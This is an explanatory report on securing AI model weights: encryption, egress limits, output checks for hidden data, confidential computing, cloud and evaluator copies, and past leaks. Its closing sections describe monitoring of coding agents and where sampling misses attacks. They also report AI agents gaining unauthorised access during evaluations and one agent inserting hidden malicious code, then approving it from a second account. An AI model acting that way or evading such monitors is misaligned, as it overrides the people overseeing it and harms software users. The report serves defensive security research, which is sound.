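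4. To load the copy, a serving node sends the encrypted data key to the key management system, which checks the node's identity and permissions before returning the plain data key.

A thief who copies the whole store gets encrypted weights and encrypted keys, and can use neither. Loading the model requires permission from both the store and the key management system. As with the terms of an access policy, this arrangement is much safer if different people administer the two systems.

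Encryption also makes it safer to keep backups, but the company can lose the key. At SL5, RAND calls for having no way to recover a lost key, because an attacker could also use any recovery system. A company that loses the key would then lose every copy that depends on it.

### Expiry and verified deletion

People rarely delete old copies, so it is safer to make deletion the default. The company gives every copy an expiry date, and the storage system deletes the copy on that date unless the owner renews it. If evaluation teams make five copies a week and each lasts 30 days, there will be about 21 at any time, compared with 260 after a year if none expire. Milestones and backups need longer expiry periods, and the system should warn the owner before deleting anything that the company can't recreate.

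An ordinary delete command usually removes only the file's entry in an index. The data stays on the drive until something overwrites it, and the storage system may also keep earlier versions, snapshots and backups. Overwriting a file doesn't reliably erase it on a solid-state drive, which tends to write the new data elsewhere and leave the old data in place.

Destroying the master key makes all these leftovers impossible to decrypt. Deleting only the encrypted data key isn't enough, since backups may contain it. A company that wants to erase copies one at a time therefore needs a separate master key for each. Destroying the master key doesn't help if a serving node has saved the weights unencrypted on its own disk.

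To verify a deletion, the security team can confirm that the key management system has destroyed the key, check that an attempt to load the copy fails, and search for unencrypted leftovers. It can also have any drives leaving the building physically destroyed. These steps cannot rule out an unrecorded copy made earlier.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a secure environment in a given time. It makes use of the size of the weights, which are far larger than a password file or a customer's records. The time needed to send a copy is:

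**time = size in bits ÷ permitted bits per second**

The trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), 44 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and 185 days at 1 Mbit/s. A traffic limit still slows an attacker who has got past every access check, as long as the attacker can't change the limit.

Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025. If its security systems detect unusual traffic that could be a theft of weights, they can block it. The company expected to eventually make the limits low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights out before being noticed, but did not say it had done so. It also found that setting limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

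Limits that slow a thief down give the company more time to notice the theft, but without monitoring they only delay the loss. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so an attacker who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If the daily chance is 1%, an attacker who needs 185 days has about a 16% chance of finishing.

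At SL4, RAND moves the limit into hardware, for example by using cables with a low maximum speed, so that an attacker who takes over the network software can't raise it. It suggests capping total output at about 5% of the weights' size per year, which for the 2 TB model is 100 GB, or an average of 25 kilobits per second. RAND also recommends running a program inside the protected environment that constantly tries to copy itself out. If it succeeds, the company has found a route that the limit doesn't cover.

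### Why the limits are weaker than they look

A thief doesn't have to send the weights at full size. RAND advises companies to assume that four bits per weight are enough, and that part of a model may be useful without the rest. It recommends setting traffic limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

Brown and colleagues found that even this may be too optimistic. Developers normally compress models to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6% after the repair. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Their most alarming figure, 160-fold for a 70-billion-parameter model, is an extrapolation from how closely the compressed weights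 matched the originals, and they did not repair and test a model of that size.

The table shows how 16-fold compression would affect the trillion-parameter model if it worked as well there. The last column assumes a 1% daily chance of detection.

| Version | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | Chance of detection at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days | 84% |
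| Four-bit | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days | 37% |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 GB | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 11% |

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences: making weights harder to compress, making them harder to find, and marking them so that investigators can trace a stolen copy. They considered the marks, called forensic watermarks, the most promising because they are cheap and reasonably hard to remove. If each copy had its own mark and the register recorded it, a company could find out which copy had leaked, but only after the thief had the weights.

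A patient attacker can also stay below any limit that triggers an alarm. A leak that takes three years may be harmless if the model is outdated by then, but a model that could help someone build a weapon stays dangerous for longer.

Legitimate traffic is probably the hardest problem. A research cluster can work with very little outgoing data, while a public service must send answers to users all day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the example of a 1 TB model with 1,000 GB of outgoing traffic a day. RAND's 5% cap would allow 50 GB a year, which the service would use up in 72 minutes. RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

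### Checking the answers for hidden data

A company has to send out its model's answers, but it can check them for hidden data. An attacker who controls a serving node could hide data in ordinary-looking answers by manipulating which plausible words the model chooses. This is a form of steganography, or hiding one message inside another.

Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on a company's ability to repeat the choice of each token in a model's output. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software uses random numbers to pick one. If those numbers come from a recorded starting value, called a seed, a trusted server can replay the same prompt and work out which token the node should have sent. A different token may be a sign of tampering, but it may also be harmless, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and this can change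 the outcome when two tokens are almost tied.

On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%. This slows theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing the 1 TB in the example would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The one-day figure assumes that hidden data could fill all the traffic without the method. The method detects tampering with the serving software, but not a model that reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour. It also requires a trusted server that can run the model, and that server holds another copy of the weights to protect.

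Later work has found weaknesses in this defence and ways to improve it. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that prompts designed to make answers more random can cut the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, describe a monitor that limits false alarms. Harmless rounding differences caused at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of complete answers, depending on the model, so a company can't investigate every mismatch. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at one and triggers an alarm at 200. The score rises when suspicious mismatches are more common than in normal traffic, and a mismatch counts for more when the two leading tokens were not close to a tie. As long as traffic resembles the sample used to set up the monitor, the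 chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%. The company may have to set it up again if the serving software or the kind of prompts users send changes.

The monitor was tested on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers each. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied, and detection then varied a lot. The monitor caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token from one 32-billion-parameter model, but none from a 30-billion-parameter model of a different design, even at 0.03 bits per token.

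At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the four-bit trillion-parameter model would take about 130 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 10,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. That is a good reason to keep master keys off the serving nodes, because a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key to decrypt it.

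### Sending less data in the first place

A company can also set a lower egress limit if it compresses its legitimate answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to compress chatbot text. Adapting the small model to the topic of the conversation cut the compressed size from 18% of the original to 9%. Compression helps the defender more than the thief because weights are generally harder to compress than text, although a thief could use the same methods on stolen text.

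Their more radical design puts a small model outside the secure environment and the powerful model inside. The small model drafts an answer, asks the powerful model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and uses the replies to revise it. Only the ten one-bit replies leave the secure environment. On easier tests in mathematics and science, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first failed but a stronger model had solved. On harder tests, the range was 7% to 38%.

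These results probably overstate how well the design would work in a real service. The powerful model was given the correct answer, which it wouldn't have for a real user's question. On the easier tests, the small model improved about as much when it answered its own questions, so a large part of the gain came from checking its work. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test open-ended tasks such as writing or advice. Few customers would pay for a frontier model and accept a smaller model's answer with ten corrections, so the design seems better suited to a model that a company considers too dangerous to serve normally.

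### Confidential computing

Encryption in storage stops protecting the weights when a server loads them, because GPUs can't run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed. Confidential computing protects the weights at this stage by decrypting them only inside a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. Loading a model works roughly like this:

1. The processor sets aside protected memory and calculates a fingerprint of the software that will run there.
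2. It signs a report of the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
3. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, it sends the data key in a form that only the protected environment can open.
5. The approved software decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

A server administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's password, can then restart or switch off the machine but can't read the weights from its memory. If someone alters the serving software, its fingerprint changes and the key management system withholds the key. This check is stronger than a workload identity, which may prove only that the right scheduler started the program.

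RAND makes confidential computing part of SL4, with stricter conditions than this basic version. The environment has to generate the encryption key itself and keep it inside. It may run only signed code that the company has audited, and that code may output only the model's answers. The hardware also has to resist physical attacks, which GPU-based confidential computing available in 2024 did not do.

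Approved software can still have flaws, and an attacker who exploits one is working inside the protected memory. Approving a new version also takes time, which matters more to researchers who change their code every day than to a serving team with a stable product. The model's answers still have to leave the protected memory, so a company also needs egress limits and output checks.

In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but thought it was not yet ready for production use. It still needed work two years later, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing came fourth for importance but was not among the top six for cost-effectiveness.

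### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues rank a tamper-proof secure weight module, which would keep the weights inside specialised hardware permanently, eighth in importance. The idea comes from the hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that holds a secret key and uses it on request without revealing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most important keys with HSMs.

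RAND proposed a version for model weights in 2024, as one of two ways to store them at SL5. The module would run the model and carry out limited further training, but would have no function for outputting the weights. The hardware would enforce this restriction, so neither an attacker nor the company's own staff could remove it by changing the software. In the confidential computing design, by contrast, the company or an attacker who controlled the approval process could approve new software that exports the weights.

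RAND knew of no working example of the module, and Gekker and colleagues still describe it as something to design and build. The specification also needs work, because RAND asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard for such devices, but the standard has only four levels.

An ordinary hardware security module (HSM) protects a key of a few hundred or a few thousand bits, which fits easily on one chip. A large model can need several GPUs to answer a question, so the modules would have to exchange data very quickly without exposing it. Training is harder to protect because thousands of GPUs update the weights together, and the values they exchange could reveal the weights. Even with the weights protected, a thief could imitate the model by collecting its answers.

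RAND also leaves open whether one module should be able to copy its weights to another. This would let a company add serving nodes within minutes, but an attacker who built a convincing fake module might receive a copy. Otherwise, a company that wanted to add 1,000 nodes would have to load all their modules inside its isolated network and carry them to the data centre.

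## What happens to copies held by cloud providers, testers and partners?

A developer can enforce two-party approval, storage rules and egress limits only on systems it controls. Once it sends a weight copy to another organisation, that organisation's administrators, devices and firewalls control who can reach it. The developer can require equivalent protection by contract and send auditors to check, but requests for the copy no longer go through the developer's policy engine.

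### One model, several operators

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the "surfaces" for each of its models, meaning the services through which people use them:

| Models | Surfaces |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older commercial models | Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex, Microsoft Azure |
| Claude Gov, for national security work | Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds |
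| Other fine-tuned models | Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock |
| Research models and models that produce training data | Internal only |

A surface, or way to reach a model, may involve a separate copy under someone else's control, as Amazon Bedrock does. According to *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS copies a developer's software into a "Model Deployment Account" after the developer delivers a model. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. There is one account per developer in every region where Bedrock is available, and developers have no access to any of them.

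AWS presents this as a protection for customers, because it stops Anthropic from reading their prompts. It also stops Anthropic from logging in to count the copies of its model, see who has opened them or confirm that AWS has deleted an old one. The accounts work as compartments, since an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically reach the same model in another region. But a single team runs all the accounts, and they would no longer be separate if one administrator had rights over every one of them.

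Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 AWS regions, from Cape Town to São Paulo, where customers can use Claude. The weights aren't necessarily in all 27, because a "global" request can go to any region with spare capacity. Seven regions, in Japan, Australia, Sweden, Ireland and the United States, can process a request without sending it elsewhere, so they must have the weights loaded.

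Microsoft's arrangement has changed. An early version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a preview in which Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft's Azure cloud handled only billing and access. This was still the case in April 2026, when Sondre (2026), a user of Microsoft's support forum, contrasted it with Bedrock and Vertex, which run Claude on the cloud provider's infrastructure. Customers can now choose between Anthropic's infrastructure and Azure's. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* and Microsoft, Anthropic operates the service even when it runs on Azure.

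Anthropic probably has the least insight into Claude Gov, because it doesn't monitor how people use the model. Those users all have at least a Secret clearance and work inside an accredited government network, which should keep most outsiders away from the weights.

### Who is responsible for what?

Cloud providers describe their duties through a "shared responsibility model". AWS protects the buildings, machines and software that make up its cloud, while customers protect their own content, passwords and settings. This division is meant for a company that rents computers. A developer that supplies a model for other people to use is an additional party, and its position depends on who operates the service:

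| Task | Claude on Bedrock | Claude on Azure infrastructure | Anthropic's own service on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which model to supply | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Running the serving software and its accounts | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Protecting the building and the hardware | AWS | Microsoft | The owner of the machines |
| Protecting the customer's login and keys | The customer | The customer | The customer |

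The customer's security matters least for protecting the weights. A customer's key only lets its holder query the model, so a thief could run up a bill or collect answers to imitate the model, but couldn't download it. Some of these keys are still weak. Bedrock's long-term keys, for example, never expire unless someone sets an expiry date, and AWS recommends them only for experimentation.

A developer has more control over its weights when it operates the service itself, but some customers would prefer that the cloud provider did. InfoQ (2026) reports that even when Claude runs on Azure, safety systems can flag a customer's data for review by Anthropic, which takes the data outside Azure. There is also no option to keep processing within Europe. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. Customers like this bank give developers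 a commercial reason to hand cloud providers more copies of the weights.

Even when Anthropic operates the service, someone else may own the machine and be able to physically open it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from that owner, but this works only if the hardware resists physical attack.

### The dispute over Anthropic's compute providers

In late 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy by running Claude in other companies' data centres. Under that policy, Anthropic had promised that models with ASL-3 protection would be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal their weights. The argument had five premises:

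1. The security of a company's weights is at most as good as the security of its compute providers.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a corporate espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a machine running the model.
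5. Anthropic's policy covers theft by corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for teams at its own providers.

The critic's complaint was that a published commitment should mean what it appears to mean. They didn't call Anthropic's use of the clouds reckless. They also considered the attack unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would think it worth attempting within a year at about 6%.

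The claim that weights are only as secure as the compute provider is right whenever the provider can get at usable weights. If anything, it understates the risk when a developer uses several providers, because their risks add up. Suppose a developer and two of its cloud providers each have a 0.5% chance of losing a copy in a year, and a third provider has a 2% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.995^3 × 0.98, or about 3.5%. Halving the developer's own risk only reduces this to 3.2%, while halving the weakest provider's risk reduces it to 2.5%.

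Amazon and Google clearly hold copies of the weights. The critic inferred other locations from the list of regions offering Claude, which overstates the spread for the reason given above. They worried most about Microsoft, whose data centres they believed to be less secure, and assumed that Claude's arrival on Foundry had put weights in them. At that time, however, Foundry was passing requests to Anthropic's infrastructure. The concern became more relevant in 2026, when Anthropic began to run Claude on Azure as well.

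The main technical disagreement was whether a provider's staff could extract the weights. Another participant pointed to Nitro, the system underneath AWS's servers, which gives AWS employees no means of logging in and reading a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that attackers with free access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the extra measures data centres would need. The two points are compatible, because blocking administrator logins stops a dishonest employee who tries to log in, but is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe from a team that can take a server apart with an executive's approval.

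Anthropic employees gave two replies that are hard to reconcile. A senior security employee wrote that ASL-3 protections apply to every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including the clouds, and that the company had made no exceptions, but wouldn't discuss particular partners. Another employee argued that the scenario was out of scope because a May 2025 revision had excluded "sophisticated insiders", people with access to systems that process weights. On this reading, insiders could include a partner's employees. This employee also doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft.

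The critic objected that nobody they had asked outside Anthropic understood "insider" this way. They estimated that this reading would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. The second employee then clarified that they had meant people with authorised access to the weights, so partner staff who could reach the machines but had no permission to open the weights were within scope after all. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

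This settled part of the question about scope, since both sides came to treat an unauthorised data-centre worker as someone the policy was supposed to stop. They still disagreed about whether it would. Anthropic had published nothing about its partners' controls and the critic hadn't demonstrated an attack, so both the charge that Anthropic broke its policy and the company's assurance that it didn't remain unproven.

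The policy also remained unclear about how it treats a cloud executive who has some authorised access. The second employee promised to push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic's February 2026 report keeps the same definition of a sophisticated insider, which could cover many cloud engineers.

### How LLaMA and Miqu got out

A cloud provider has a reputation and a large business to protect and employs thousands of security staff, but other recipients may have much less at stake. RAND's two examples of leading models that leaked irreversibly, LLaMA and a Mistral model, both involved copies that the developer had chosen to share.

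In February 2023, Meta announced four LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reports that government organisations could get the models too. Approved applicants downloaded the weights to their own computers. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 130 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

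About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files spread through BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file can also supply it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone even asked Meta to add the link to its own code page for the model. Meta responded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still thought its release strategy struck the right balance. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the outcome was the worst of both worlds, because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

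Meta's approval process controlled who received a copy but did little to control what happened to it afterwards. Careful vetting could help less as Meta approved more people. If each of 1,000 recipients independently carried the 0.5% risk assumed earlier for staff accounts, the chance of at least one leak would be 99%.

In a US Senate (2023) letter that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what safeguards it had to stop them from sharing the files. The senators thought Meta should have expected the leak. They also asked whether it had considered two options that would have kept the weights on its own machines: letting researchers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes questions and returns answers, or in a restricted environment run by Meta.

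The Mistral leak involved a business customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model performed unusually well and used Mistral's prompt format, and some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He said Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

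The copy carried a watermark, but this didn't prevent the leak, and Mensch didn't say whether Mistral used it to identify the customer. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. Compressing the model didn't protect it either, since another user soon converted the files back to an uncompressed format, although the lost precision can't be recovered.

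Both cases were leaks, not thefts. A thief takes a copy without permission to have it, while a leak starts with someone who was allowed to hold a copy and then passed it on or left it exposed. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, class LLaMA as "accidental exposure", a category for failures without an adversary. That describes Meta's part in the leak, but whoever posted the link presumably did so deliberately. Leaks and thefts are also harder to tell apart when insiders are involved. An employee who may use the weights on a company's servers but secretly takes a copy home for a competitor has stolen it, even though they had permission to open the file.

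A thief usually has good reason to keep quiet, so the developer may never learn of the theft, but the copy may stay with one holder. A public leak comes to light within days, but by then anyone can have the model. Nobody had to defeat Meta's or Mistral's internal security to cause these leaks, so we can learn very little from them about how well access checks or segmentation withstand an attack. Developers can most reliably prevent such leaks by giving recipients access to the model without giving them a copy.

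### Testing a model without receiving it

Outside evaluators have the greatest need for ways to test models without holding copies of the weights, because developers increasingly rely on them to look for dangerous abilities before release. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If each assessment had required a copy of the weights, the institute could have accumulated 30 sets from several competing companies.

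Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. Google supported the project. They use three levels of access:

- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator also gets some internal information, such as the probability of each token, and may be able to fine-tune the model.
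- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the values inside the model as it runs.

More access allows better tests. An evaluator with only black-box access can try a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. To show what each kind of access puts at risk, Hurel and colleagues built a matrix that rates it against several threats. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without this access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings most relevant to weight copies:

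| Kind of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that continues after it should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Using the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

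Asking a model questions gets a "medium", even though an evaluator can't download weights that way, because Hurel and colleagues count distillation from a model's answers as a form of model theft. For limiting weight copies alone, an API is clearly the safest option in the table.

The matrix, combined with the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, suggests when a developer can avoid transferring a copy, although it rates risks and doesn't prescribe a method for each test.

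An API is enough for any test that depends only on what the model writes, such as whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack. It can also cover most grey-box work, because the developer can add token probabilities to the answers and fine-tune the model on an evaluator's data while keeping the resulting weights on its own servers. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting each connection to the functions the agreed test requires.

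A supervised session suits an evaluator who needs to inspect selected values inside the model. The evaluator works on the developer's machines for a fixed period, while the developer logs the session and reviews any data that leaves those machines. An evaluator could still copy out the weights a little at a time, so the egress limits that apply to the developer's own researchers should apply here too.

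When a test needs the full weights, the evaluator can go to a secure facility or connect to a "no-export environment", where they can run their own code but can't take files away. The isolated room RAND describes for a developer's own staff would serve the same purpose. The main disadvantage is that the developer controls the environment where outsiders judge its model. It may also see which tests they run, so evaluators need some assurance that it isn't interfering or preparing the model for particular questions.

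The hardest case is probably an evaluator that can't take its test data to the developer. A government laboratory that wants to test a model with classified weapons data can't send its questions to a company's ordinary servers, and may not be able to bring the data to the company's building. Someone then has to move the weights to a system cleared for the data, as with Claude Gov. A developer that agrees to this can at least send a single registered, watermarked copy to a named facility and set a date for destroying it.

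Even when the weights stay on the developer's own systems, other sensitive information can leak. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation results, which can include working methods for getting round a model's safeguards. They recommend that accounts expire automatically, that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access, and that contracts require data to be destroyed afterwards. They make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the contractual ones. This seems right, since a small research group can promise to be careful but can't be expected to match a frontier company's defences.

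The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The matrix also rates each kind of access without counting the people who have it. White-box access is rated "high" whether one evaluator has it or fifty, although each additional account or transferred copy is another way the weights could leak.

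## What evidence is there that these measures work?

Most of the risk figures so far rest on assumptions, such as a 0.5% yearly chance that an attacker compromises a given account. The calculations show how much a control would help if those assumptions were right. Testing them requires observing real attacks or staging realistic ones, and there is little public evidence from either for model weights.

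### What good evidence would be

The most convincing evidence would be a controlled comparison, in which similar companies do and don't divide their systems into compartments and researchers count the thefts in each group. This is hopeless in practice because thefts are rare and there are few frontier AI companies. Suppose that segmentation halves a company's yearly chance of losing its weights, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need:

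**7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300 company-years in each group**

With five companies in each group, the study would take about 460 years. Companies also choose their own security, so those with better compartments probably spend more on other security measures too, and researchers couldn't easily separate the effects.

A company can find out much sooner whether these measures work by counting the copies an attacker can reach instead of the copies attackers steal. In a red-team exercise, hired attackers try to break in under agreed rules. The small company with 40 copies could give its red team an ordinary laptop and a week, and count the copies the team can reach. It could then divide the network into zones and repeat the exercise with a new team. If the access map is accurate, the count should fall from 40 to three. The company could also plant a dummy file as large as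 the real weights and record how much of it the red team gets out of the company before anyone notices.

A red team that succeeds has proved that a flaw exists. One that fails has proved much less. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is:

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

Ten failures in a row by a red team are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, since at that rate ten straight failures would happen 5% of the time. By the same calculation, 50 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%. Both figures apply only to attackers like the red team. Results from a few specialists working for three weeks don't show how well a state operation with a thousand people and several years would do.

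Breach investigations provide a third kind of evidence. A good one establishes where the attacker started, which boundaries held and which failed, so it can show how a particular control performed against a real attacker. RAND's advice to centralise copies is based partly on two such cases, the stolen Veterans Affairs laptop and Uber's backups. But investigators can study only the breaches that somebody noticed, which probably excludes many of the most skilful attacks.

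Early press reports of breaches are weak evidence of whether these measures work. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, relays a New York Times report from 4 December 2026. The Times reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to get into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify this. A presidential order told federal agencies to adopt zero trust in 2021, but it would be premature to treat the reported breach as a failure of the approach without knowing whether the affected networks had adopted it, how the hackers got in and how far they got.

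Surveys by security vendors are weaker evidence still. A typical survey asks managers whether they have adopted zero trust and how many breaches they have had, and favourable answers help the vendor sell its product. Even an unbiased survey can miss breaches, because managers can report only the ones they know about. A company may therefore report more breaches after it improves its monitoring, and a company with no monitoring may report none.

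### Measured tests of monitoring

Anthropic has published test results for one relevant control, its automated monitoring of coding agents. The monitor reads what agents do after they have done it, and it bears on weight theft mainly where an agent misuses its access or follows an attacker's instructions. In the version that Anthropic described in February 2026, a supervising model checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The company tested the supervisor on four sets of recorded or simulated sessions that contained harmful actions:

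| Test set | Sessions | Share the supervisor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by outside safety researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that staff edited to add an attack | 5 | 100% |

These are good results, but the most realistic set is also the smallest, with only five sessions. Catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%, by the same formula as for red teams. The people who edited those sessions also didn't revise their attacks after seeing whether the monitor caught them, which a patient attacker might be able to do.

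How often the supervisor checks actions matters as much as how well it judges them. When it checks an action, it also reads the earlier actions in the session, so it can catch a harmful command late. Suppose it has a 10% chance of checking each action and would miss 9% of attacks even if it checked every action. If the agent takes 19 more actions after the harmful one, the chance of catching it is 0.91 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 80%. If the agent stops immediately, the chance is only about 9%, and an agent can send out a password or key with a single command.

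The steps after the supervisor raises an alarm are largely untested. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and around 20 full sessions. Anthropic tested the supervisor but not the filter, so the 91% figure doesn't apply to the whole process. The company also hadn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch subtle misbehaviour.

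By August, Anthropic had changed its monitoring system and extended it to more kinds of traffic. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives sampling rates of 100% for responses in one category of agent traffic, 25% for higher-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% for other internal traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% for the rest. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if the monitor samples each request independently, it has only about an 18% chance of reading any part of an incident that consists of 100 requests.

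A staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models and their safeguards, also spent three weeks red-teaming this monitoring in February and March 2026. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic sensibly withheld details of the remaining ones from the public version of its report, but this means outsiders cannot judge how serious they are.

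All of these results concern what AI agents do, so they can't be used to estimate the daily chance of detecting a weight theft in progress, which was assumed to be 1% in the egress calculations. To make that estimate possible, Anthropic would need to publish results from exercises in which someone tried to move a very large file out of a protected environment.

### Boundaries that failed without a strong attacker

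Segmentation had some unplanned tests in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the evaluations. The models weren't supposed to reach the internet, but a misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment let them.

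Together with the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, these incidents are fairly strong evidence that a boundary can exist in a system's design but be missing from the system as built. Hardware keys, approved devices and two-party approval for weight access do little against such a failure, because no one was logging in or asking for weights. A second boundary and regular tests from inside, which OpenAI turned to after its own incident, do address it. Such tests would reveal a wrong setting within minutes, before any capable model or attacker found it.

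A separate test that summer is relevant to two-party approval but not to isolation, because the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, again without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, according to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent tried to insert hidden malicious code into an open-source software project. It then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

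A company can tie each account to one employee and one hardware key, unlike a public software site, where anyone can open two accounts. The attempt is still a useful warning, because using two accounts defeats any approval system that counts accounts instead of people. A company that lets agents work under their users' logins should require the second approval to come from a human, on a system the agent cannot use.

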